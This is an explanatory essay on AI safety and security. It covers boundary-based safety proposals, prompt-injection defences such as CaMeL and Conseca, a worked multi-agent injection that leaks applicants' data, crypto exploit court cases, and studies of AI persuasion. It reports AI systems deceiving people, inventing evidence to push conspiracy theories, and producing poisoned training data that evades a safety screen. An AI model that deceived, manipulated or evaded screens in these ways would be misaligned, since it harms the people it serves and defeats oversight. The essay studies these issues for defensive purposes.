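Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. A person's inside includes her thoughts. Her active boundary is the part of her surface that she mostly controls, such as her hands and voice. Her passive boundary is the part that the world mostly controls, such as what reaches her eyes and ears. Everything else is her environment. The amount of information that leaks in past the boundary, which Critch calls infiltration, is

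I(next inside and active boundary; environment | inside and both boundaries).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose an observer already knows her present state and everything she perceives. Infiltration is the number of extra bits the environment would reveal to that observer about what she does and thinks next. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak from the inside to the outside. When both are zero, the boundary is a Markov blanket, meaning the inside and the outside are independent given the boundary. Real boundaries leak, so Critch requires only that the leaks stay small.

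If an electrode in the woman's brain raises her arm whenever a coin in the next room lands heads, the coin provides 1 bit of information about her next movement that nothing in her present state reveals, so infiltration is 1 bit. If somebody instead calls out "heads" and she decides to raise her arm, infiltration is zero, because the information reached her through her ears.

None of this refers to what she wants. Critch considers that an advantage, because very different beings could agree on whether a boundary is intact even if they agreed on little else. Critch also suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm wherever many living systems interact, but labels this as speculation. Scott Garrabrant, who works on similar mathematics, called the essay his favourite thing on LessWrong in a year, but disliked its division of the boundary into active and passive parts and its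 picture of a living thing persisting along a single line of time.

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed to build a safety plan on the work on boundaries. He conjectured that people could find a set of measurements they understood such that keeping them all near zero would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe. He called this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, after deontic logic, which covers what is permitted and forbidden, and he was optimistic about it largely because of the work on boundaries. The plan aimed to limit some of the worst outcomes and leave everyone with at least their previous standard of living, not to work out what humanity would ideally want. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces a comment in which he described defending people's boundaries as "nowhere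 near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'". He now regards the 2022 draft as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, a later programme that also seeks safety through mathematical proof.

Dalrymple does not think boundaries are enough by themselves. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he agrees that designers would probably have to specify clean air and clean water separately. An AI that only guarded boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary. The AI would also need rules for consent. Without them, it would stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient who had asked for the operation. Dalrymple hoped Critch could supply such rules, but did not see how to work out the mathematics himself.

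A commenter on the 2023 compilation gave a harder example, in which an AI takes over all the work of the economy and waits until people can no longer manage without it. It then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive, and everyone dies without the AI having crossed any boundary. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised to support people, stopping would be a kind of theft. This reply doesn't cover an AI that had promised nothing. Non-obstruction deals with the case more easily, since people with almost any goal would have done better if they had never switched the AI on.

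Drawing the boundary can also be difficult. A reader of the 2024 dialogue asked when a baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol one person may feed another. People would probably answer by considering what the boundary is supposed to protect, which brings back some of the questions about value that the measure was meant to avoid.

### When the person changes her mind

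The woman with a year off decides to write a novel and discusses it with system B. A week later she wants to open a bakery instead.

By the standard of her first goal, P, she would have scored 4 with the machine off and now scores 0, because she is not writing anything. By the standard of her second goal, Q, she would have scored 5 with the machine off and now scores 10. A rule that holds P fixed counts the conversation as harmful, while a rule that switches to Q counts it as a great help. Under the second rule, system B could also easily stop obstructing novelists by talking them out of writing novels.

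Neither rule depends on what B told her. B may have made up a report that publishers were closing, or it may have truthfully reminded her that she had hated every writing course she took and spent her weekends baking. The scores are the same in both cases, so holding P fixed rules out both the lie and the honest conversation, while following Q permits both.

Turner's definition holds P fixed. He saw manipulation as steering people towards one action whatever they wanted at the start. If a shopper asks an AI about shoes and would have ended up with the blue pair whatever their taste, the AI has probably manipulated the shopper. This test would count a system B as manipulative if it turned every novelist and sailor into a baker. It might also count a doctor as manipulative if the doctor's accurate account of lung disease persuades every patient to stop smoking, because good evidence can lead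 people with different wishes to the same decision.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong had observed that the strongest protection against manipulation requires knowledge of human values. Turner agreed, since an AI would have to know which kinds of persuasion serve a person's real goal. He still hoped that machines built to empower people would have little incentive to manipulate them, or that any manipulation would at least have mild consequences.

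Heitzig and Potham avoid choosing between P and Q. Their robot assumes that a person's goals might change at any time, so it values her power, meaning her ability to reach every goal she might have. Giving up the novel doesn't change her power if she could still write it if she wanted to. The robot therefore gains nothing by changing her mind, but it also has no reason to object if somebody else changes it with a lie.

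The robot does have a reason to object if she then does something irreversible, such as selling her boat to pay for the bakery's ovens. Heitzig and Potham expect it to delay by asking for confirmation and then to obey, because a person whose orders it never carried out would have less power. For the owner of Dai's fortress, this would mean a short wait before she signed everything away. Waiting helps when someone acts on impulse or misspeaks, but her advisers have already looked for the mistake and failed to find it.

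The robot might even deceive people itself. Sometimes everyone does badly because each person correctly expects the others not to cooperate. A robot that led them to expect cooperation could make them all better able to reach their goals, and Heitzig and Potham think theirs might do this. They are not sure this deception would be undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased human power overall. For designers who object, they suggest penalizing the robot for giving people false beliefs about one another. That penalty would not cover lies about other subjects, such as the book trade.

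A persuasive argument, sound or not, reaches a person through her eyes or ears, so it causes no infiltration on Critch's measure. Critch adds that crossing a boundary is not a violation if it respects the other party's own way of making decisions, as when two single-celled organisms both open up to exchange DNA. But a person's way of making decisions includes how she responds to arguments, and a manipulator uses that just as a teacher does. In a later essay, which the 2023 compilation quotes, Critch wrote that an AI must not interfere with people's perceptions or thoughts in a way that "diminishes the human's autonomy" to decide whether to correct the AI. This requirement is sensible, but whether an AI meets it cannot be calculated from bits alone. Critch also noted that there are good rules for changing beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, and wondered where anyone could find similar rules for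 changing preferences, except in people's existing preferences about which rules to use.

Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether there is a fixed P to protect. They cite evidence that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, especially with technology that adapts to them, and they propose treating alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop. An AI that talks to somebody every day will probably influence what she wants even if nobody intends it to, so their account describes the woman's situation better than either rule does. Their proposal still requires a standard for good development, and she cannot provide one just by reporting that she now wants a bakery.

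## Can a subverted machine be recognised from rules alone?

A robot servant should be an easier case than a woman who changes her mind about a bakery, because its owner can decide in advance whom it should obey, keep a copy of every letter it reads and have an engineer inspect its program. Dai still asked, in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, how anyone could define a "subverted" machine without mentioning goals. Computer scientists have tried to do this with several definitions, some of which predate Dai's question.

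### Letters that change nothing

The strictest definition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described in 1982. They wanted to protect secrets on shared computers. Under their rule, a user without clearance sees the same results whatever the users with clearance are doing, and so learns nothing about them. Reversing the rule gives protection against tampering: untrusted inputs must not affect trusted outputs. Write t for the owner's orders, u and u′ for any two batches of post from strangers, and Out for what the servant does. The servant satisfies noninterference if

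Out(t, u) = Out(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

No letter can turn such a servant against its owner, because the servant acts the same way whatever the letter contains. The definition requires only a list of the inputs that the owner trusts. It doesn't refer to what the owner, the sender or the servant wants.

Szabo's postconditions cannot express this rule, because a postcondition tests a single run of a program, while noninterference compares one run with another. A payment of $120 looks the same whether or not a letter influenced it. To detect the influence, an engineer has to work out what the servant would have paid after reading a different letter.

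The rule makes the servant useless for dealing with post. If the owner says "pay the plumber's bill", the right payment is $120 when the bill is for $120 and $150 when it is for $150, but noninterference requires the same payment in both cases. Engineers therefore allow exceptions. For example, they might let a bill determine the amount of a payment but not who receives it. Each exception is made because the servant could not do its job otherwise, so choosing the exceptions requires knowing what the job is.

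### A servant on the wrong errand

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a program that did serious damage although nobody had altered it. A company sold time on a shared computer and provided a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler was allowed to write to the directory that held the company's billing records because it stored statistics there. Customers could choose a file for some of its output, and when one customer chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

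Hardy called this kind of program a *confused deputy*, meaning one that misuses its legitimate authority because somebody with less authority has misdirected it. In his story, the compiler was allowed to write to the billing records, and the customer was allowed to choose where the output went. The mistake was to use the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. Object capabilities prevent this, because a customer without access to the billing records has no reference to them to pass to the compiler.

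An engineer diagnosing a confused deputy must know on whose behalf the program was acting at each step, but not why the customer named that file. The loss would have been the same whether the customer was spiteful or mistyped a name, and the same remedy would have prevented it.

### Orders and information in one stream

AI assistants are much easier to misdirect than a compiler. A large language model receives both its user's request and the emails and web pages it reads for the user as text, so it may treat a sentence in an email as an order. This is called *prompt injection*, and it is indirect when the order comes from material the assistant reads rather than from the user.

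Developers can train a model to disregard such orders, filter them out or mark the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods generally depend on what a model has learned and give no hard guarantee. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead present CaMeL, a system that limits what can happen if a hostile message fools the model that reads it. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another read the untrusted text.

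In a small example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a channel of messages.

1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send him "Meeting at 3pm".
2. A *quarantined* model, which cannot use any tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
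3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it, and does not show the address to the privileged model.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and allows or refuses the action.

A hostile message in the channel cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the steps never saw it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may select among the branches of a plan but cannot create a new one. If the user says to pay an invoice below $500 and ask about anything larger, an invoice can determine which of these happens but cannot make the assistant delete a file. In the notation used for noninterference,

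Plan(t, u) = Plan(t, u′).

CaMeL therefore guarantees noninterference for the plan but not for the values the plan uses. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the user's goals beyond the request itself.

The assistant needs policies on how values are used, because a hostile message can still lead the quarantined model to return a stranger's address. A rule against messaging untrusted recipients would stop the assistant from using that address. But the label records where an address came from, not whose it is, so the rule would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel. The user can keep a trusted address book, but this only helps with people already in it.

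*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, with comparable performance on the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest". The system's structure is a stronger reason for confidence than the benchmark result, because it keeps all untrusted text out of the planner's view, while a benchmark can include only the attacks its makers thought of.

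### Several servants, each following the rules

That confidence does not automatically extend to a system with more than one assistant. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three assistants and protected each with CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. The coordinator never read the database text itself, but its program inserted the summary into its instructions to the messenger, which treated everything from the coordinator as a user's request. A hostile instruction in the database therefore reached the messenger as a trusted one, and the messenger sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to Julie.

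Each of the three assistants followed a plan based only on what it had reason to trust, but the system as a whole did not, because text that one assistant treated as untrusted became another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such assistants with at least one untrusted source. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between assistants separately and preserves the labels.

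The researchers tested multi-CaMeL with five language models on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each assistant separately and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. These figures reflect the separation alone, because the researchers switched off the policies on values. The assistants completed fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

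CaMeLoT addresses a different gap. CaMeL checks each action as it comes up, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about a whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the assistant's program into a diagram of every state it could reach, and a model checker, which searches such diagrams exhaustively, tests it before the assistant does anything. One of their rules for a computer security team is

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation)).

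Under the rule, the assistant may never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path through the plan breaks this rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. Loops are hard to follow exactly, so the checker considers more paths than could occur and sometimes rejects a safe plan.

The rules can also require something to happen. For example, an open incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on. Prohibitions alone cannot catch a servant that quietly stops doing its work. CaMeLoT takes some of these requirements from the team's standing policies and can extract others from the user's request, in which case it is checking whether a plan does what the user asked for.

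### What the errand was for

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives an example in which no label on the data can settle whether an AI assistant should follow an instruction. An employee sends an email asking the recipient to forward every message about urgent security vulnerabilities to a work address. The recipient's assistant should forward them if it has been told to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if it has been asked to sort the inbox. The email, the sender and the action are the same in both cases.

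The Conseca system derives permissions from the user's purpose. A language model reads the request and some trusted information, such as the list of colleagues, and writes a policy for that task alone. Ordinary software then enforces the policy, so instructions in a hostile email cannot override it. For the request "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the policy allowed the user, Alice, to send mail to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line, and banned deletion.

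Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with three simpler arrangements on 20 office tasks, averaging over five trials.

| Permissions | Tasks completed out of 20 | Inappropriate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **No restrictions** | 14.0 | No |
| **Everything except deletion** | 12.2 | No |
| **Nothing that changes a file or sends mail** | 0.0 | Yes |
| **Conseca** | 12.0 | Yes |

The researchers devised the tasks themselves and used a basic assistant, so the figures are only a first indication. But they illustrate the trade-off that noninterference posed in its extreme form. A fixed rule strict enough to stop the forwarding also stopped all the work, while Conseca allowed most of it by taking account of what the user wanted done.

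Alice's policy also shows how rough an account of purpose can be. It would block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down" but allow a pointless one to any colleague if the subject contained the right word. Tsai and Bagdasarian say that such policies are only as good as their writer's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and what the task requires. To protect the policy writer, it is shown only trusted information, so it cannot work out in advance what to allow if the user says, "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The user has deliberately made the email a source of instructions, so the separation on which CaMeL relies no longer matches what the user wants.

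Other designs also take purpose into account. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) has developers write the rules before any request arrives, but it still gives one function different rules for different intentions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls for checking at every step who issued the command, whether the overall task is sanctioned, whether the action serves that task and whether information has stayed within its permitted boundaries. Good records can be used to check the command's source and the movement of information, but whether an action serves a task depends on what the task is for.

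None of this is a theory of goals. Conseca works from a sentence Alice typed and takes no account of why she has a job or what she would want on reflection. A stated purpose and a list of trusted sources seem to be enough to recognise most misuse of an assistant.

### The servant's favourite supplier

The servant that favours the hostile AI's supplier when two offers are equally good is harder to recognise, because its bias appears only where the owner has left it a choice. Suppose it runs on CaMeL and is told to get two quotations for firewood and pay the better supplier. Its plan comes entirely from the owner, and both suppliers are on her approved list. If the quotations tie, paying either supplier serves the task, so every check described so far lets the biased payment through.

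Engineers can close some of the routes to this outcome. If the model that compares quotations starts afresh each time, last month's letters cannot have biased it. But the model might have been biased from the start. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data for a small research model and practise against a safety screen. With enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still made the research model misaligned.

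The owner could look for bias in the servant's choices. If the servant settled ties by tossing a fair coin, it would choose one particular supplier 20 times in a row only about once in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). She could also show the servant the same pair of quotations with the names exchanged. If its choice follows the name and not the offer, the name is influencing its decision. This tests for interference from an input that must not matter, the supplier's name, and requires no theory of the servant's goals. A servant that recognised the test could behave well until it was over, so she would need to hide it among ordinary quotations.

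Finding the pattern does not prove subversion. A loyal servant might prefer the same supplier because it once delivered through a snowstorm. The owner has to decide whether past reliability, a family connection or a pleasant telephone manner is a good reason to prefer a supplier. Once she has listed everything that may influence the choice, rules can detect an influence that is not on the list. The list is short for firewood, but if she has asked the servant to choose a school for her grandchildren, she may not be able to write it, and the hostile AI can influence the choice through considerations that belong on it.

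### When the code is the only rule

Smart contracts allow a cleaner test, since their rules are public and exact, and software carries them out. Some of their users say that "code is law", meaning that anything the software permits is allowed. If a breach were only a violation of written rules, nobody could steal from a smart contract by using it as its code allows.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, under terms that gave the code priority over any description of it. In June somebody used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. An anonymous letter, supposedly from whoever took it, argued that the contract's own terms made the ether theirs, and the software had indeed run as written.

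Most of Ethereum's users did not accept this, and in July they moved to a revised ledger that let the investors reclaim their money. A minority kept the original, now called Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers share the fund's code and their history up to the split, but record different owners for the ether afterwards. Both groups had read the code correctly, so it could not settle who owned the ether.

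American courts have since decided similar cases. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on the trading platform Mango Markets, then used the token as collateral to withdraw about $110 million of other users' funds. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision.

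Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. Mango Markets had no terms of service. Its "borrow" button came with no promise to repay, and in the judge's view the label could as easily have been "access collateral". Eisenberg had not lied about the collateral either, since the platform measured its value automatically.

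Prosecutors replied in an appeal that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment. The platform's user guide also required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid the loan. The prosecutors denied that the software made the case special, arguing that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

Even in this case, Subramanian did not treat the code as the only law. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that he judged Eisenberg's trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market. He treated what Mango's software allowed as relevant only to what people on Mango could expect from one another.

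The newest ruling goes further in the defendants' favour. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno obtained about $25 million in 12 seconds from the owners of automated trading programs on Ethereum, which made money by trading immediately before and after other people's orders. A jury could not agree on a verdict, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she found that the brothers had offered bait transactions and exploited a software flaw but had made no materially false statement. She also found that frustrating the "spirit" of a system was not in itself fraud, and that the traders' expectations about how others would behave were not promises by the brothers.

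Prosecutors had argued that one of the brothers' digital signatures was a promise to publish a valid block of transactions, but Clarke found that they had not proved this. The signature might equally have been a commitment to either propose the block or pay a penalty. On that reading, the deposit that protects Ethereum works like a price. Someone who signs an invalid block and loses the deposit has paid for what they did and has not necessarily broken a rule. Nothing in the software can determine which reading is right.

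Clarke's decision offers limited support for "code is law". She asked whether anyone had lied, not whether the code allowed the trades, and Steptoe notes that binding terms of use might have changed the analysis. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she also did not decide whether the conduct was "right or moral", or whether it violated laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Both judges reached their decisions without a theory of what the users of these systems want. They looked for promises, and the absence of any outside the code decided the wire fraud charges.

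Two thefts in 2026 gave users further reason to doubt that authorised transactions are always legitimate. On 1 April attackers took about $285 million from Drift, another trading platform, after deceiving people with administrative rights into approving transactions in advance. The software accepted the approvals because they were valid. Later that month, attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, as Mondaq's *DeFi Exploits, On-chain Interventions, And The Private Key* recounts. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, then moved about 30,766 ether of the proceeds without the attackers' private keys. Most people would say the council was recovering stolen goods, but under the rule that whoever holds the keys owns the coins, it was taking someone else's property.

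### Two masters

Even an owner who has listed every permitted influence must still consider the company that built the servant. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

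Anthropic sees that ability as part of keeping Claude aligned, while the Pentagon sees it as a way for an outsider to influence a machine that the armed forces depend on. Suppose the company sends an update that makes the model refuse some military task. The update carries a genuine signature, reaches the model through the proper channel and works as intended. The company would say it had corrected its model, but a commander who needed the task done would say somebody had subverted it. An engineer who knew every fact about the update would still need to know whom the model was supposed to serve before deciding which of them was right.

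## Can a manipulated person be recognised without knowing that person's values?

Somebody built the military's model for a purpose, even though the company and the commander disagree about what that purpose is. Nobody built the fortress owner, and only she is entitled to say what her goals should be, but her answer changes once the hostile AI's letter convinces her. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai stipulates that the letter's argument is wrong. A friend who visits her a week later can't assume that, but could still ask how her goals changed without judging whether the new ones are good. If that were enough to recognise manipulation, a guard could protect people without a theory of their values.

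### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The popular idea that manipulation is hidden influence is a version of the first, but its results differ enough to list it separately.

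| Account | Manipulation is influence that... | Clear example | Example it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypassing reason** | skips the target's deliberation | a subliminal advertisement, if such things worked | a guilt trip |
| **Covert influence** | the target is unaware of and could not easily notice | describing an operation by its survival rate to make patients choose it | a teenager nagging for a phone |
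| **Trickery** | gives the target a faulty belief, emotion or reason | Iago convincing Othello that his wife is unfaithful | peer pressure |
| **Pressure** | makes refusal costly, short of coercion | a doctor who will be upset if the patient refuses a drug | Iago again |

The accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason and as covert influence both depend on the route an influence takes. An investigator could find a subliminal message by examining the film frame by frame, without knowing what anybody in the cinema wanted. But neither account helps the fortress owner, who thinks hard about the letter and knows who sent it and what the sender hopes to get. Some philosophers extend "bypassing reason" to cover every non-rational influence. This includes graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to an interview, but still excludes a letter that consists of an argument.

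Pressure depends on what the target wants, since sulking puts no pressure on someone who enjoys the quiet, but a rough idea of what most people dislike is usually enough to recognise it. On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, so an investigator would also have to know what that judgement was. The owner, however, is acting on her better judgement as it now stands.

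The view of manipulation as trickery fits the owner's case best. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. To apply this, an investigator would have to know whether the letter's argument is sound and whether the AI believes it, but not that the owner loves her grandchildren. Other versions depend on the target's aims. In an early one, Noggle treats it as a fault to pay too much attention to things that matter less to the choice at hand, and what matters to a choice depends partly on what the chooser is trying to achieve. Robert Goodin's test is explicitly whether the interference goes against the target's presumed will.

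Mills's definition also doesn't count an AI as manipulative if it sincerely believes its own bad argument. That may be right for assigning blame, but the owner still loses the estate, and a guard wants to prevent the loss. Other philosophers say that giving bad reasons is enough for manipulation, whatever the manipulator thinks of them. A guard would need that definition, and would then have to know which arguments are bad.

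Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which reasons these are, since philosophers recognise moral, prudential and several other kinds. Prudential reasons depend heavily on the owner's goals, while moral reasons would require the guard to have a view about ethics instead.

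### When a machine can change what people want

These accounts mostly assume a human manipulator with a plan. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for a description that would also fit a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anybody. They considered four features:

- *Incentive*: influencing people raises the system's score in training, as it might for a video service that earns its reward from clicks or viewing time.
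- *Intent*: the system reliably acts on that incentive, as part of something that resembles planning.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves people worse off.

An auditor could investigate incentive, intent and covertness without asking what users value, although there is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. Harm is harder to assess without asking. One approach is to compare users with how they would have turned out without the system, but people change anyway, sometimes for the worse, and the comparison has no obvious baseline. Without its recommendation system, a video site might show random clips, the newest clips or nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline like this involves hidden value judgements. If harm were left out and all intentional influence counted as manipulation,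 the definition would cover a program that arranges maths exercises so that pupils learn more.

One proposal is for a social network to ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This replaces a theory of people's values with their own reports. It would detect when a user has slipped into compulsive scrolling and regrets it. The fortress owner, however, would give conflicting reports, objecting to the change beforehand and approving of it afterwards.

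Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise that disagreement in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of an AI serving a person has one fixed reward function, which scores outcomes according to what the person wants. In their model, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change.

Their main example is a man called Bob. In each round, an AI can leave Bob alone or show him material that turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores being shown it at −100, and the conspiracy theorist he would become scores it at +100. Suppose the AI tries to maximise the total of Bob's scores as he gives them. Over three rounds, influencing him yields

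−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so the AI converts him. An AI that always used Bob's initial scores would leave him alone. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he happened to lose interest.

The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Many people would want her teacher to persist, but no rule that looks only at the scores can protect Bob without also ending the piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that the right standard may sometimes be impossible to identify from a problem's formal structure. This supports Dai, because it rules out one way of defining "subverted" that doesn't depend on which goals are worth having.

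They compared eight possible standards, and found that each one either encourages influence people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. A cautious one of their own permits a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every state of mind θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total of the scores that a person in state θ would give. It resembles non-obstruction, with a person's possible future selves in place of her possible goals. Like a rule that holds her first goal fixed, it would keep unwelcome sound arguments from the fortress owner along with the false one, and it would leave both Bob and the piano pupil with an AI that does nothing.

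The model specifies which state of mind each action leads to, but not *how* the AI changes Bob's mind. Nora Ammann thinks the way it does so is what matters. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it can describe how a government came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies.

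Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he acquires the taste. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed. Ammann regards Daniel's change as legitimate, Elsa's as illegitimate and Finley's as somewhere in between. Her test is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, which someone can judge without having an opinion about jazz.

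By this test the fortress owner looks like Daniel, because she could have put the letter down at any point and she took it to her advisers before acting. A guard has grounds to object only when she signs away the estate, because after that she cannot change course. This protection is valuable, but it has a drawback, which Ammann accepts: the test would also rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had a way to back out. The test also doesn't protect the owner's original goals, only her ability to reconsider.

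One reader objected that people's deepest values are the ones they do not want to change, and that these include preferences about how their other values may change. If so, judging whether a change to someone's values is legitimate requires knowing at least those preferences.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

Dai can assume that there is an argument the owner cannot resist, but how easily an AI can change real people's minds has to be tested by experiment. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an early experiment in which Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Three exchanges weakened their belief, and the effect was lasting and large compared with those of other methods, which mostly fail. The result seemed encouraging because the AI appeared to be correcting people's mistakes.

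Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then ran such conversations in both directions, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. An AI argued for it or against it, and they rated it again. Automated fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with these average changes in belief:

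| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards removed** | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| **Standard** | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| **Standard, told to use only accurate claims** | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the top two rows, the size of the change does not show whether the AI was correcting people or misleading them. Asking the participants would not have helped either. Misled participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger than corrected participants did, and with the safeguards removed, their trust in AI also rose more. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, reached 99 per cent after the AI argued for it, and fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the first. Both shifts were large, but the AI had invented evidence in the first conversation, and a fact-checker could discover that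 without knowing the participant's values.

People's willingness to speak in public was a better clue than their belief. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, participants the AI had argued out of a theory became much less willing to share posts supporting it. Those it had argued into one became only slightly more willing, if at all. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may take more care when their reputation is at stake. The fortress owner's friend might therefore learn something by asking her whether she would defend her decision at a public meeting, although a pattern across hundreds of people is weak evidence about one person.

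Fact-checking helps less in politics, where many disagreements are about what people want. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The leading models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

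The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They were also less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. The combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

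Watching for falsehoods might not be enough to guard against manipulation, because they do not seem to be what makes a model persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, more of its claims were wrong but it was no more persuasive. They found more support for the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes the models persuasive, so removing the errors might leave much of the influence in place.

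Knowing the target seems to help less than many people feared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 with these details and the human opponents differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. The odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher with this version of GPT-4 than with a human (95 per cent confidence interval: 26 to 161 per cent).

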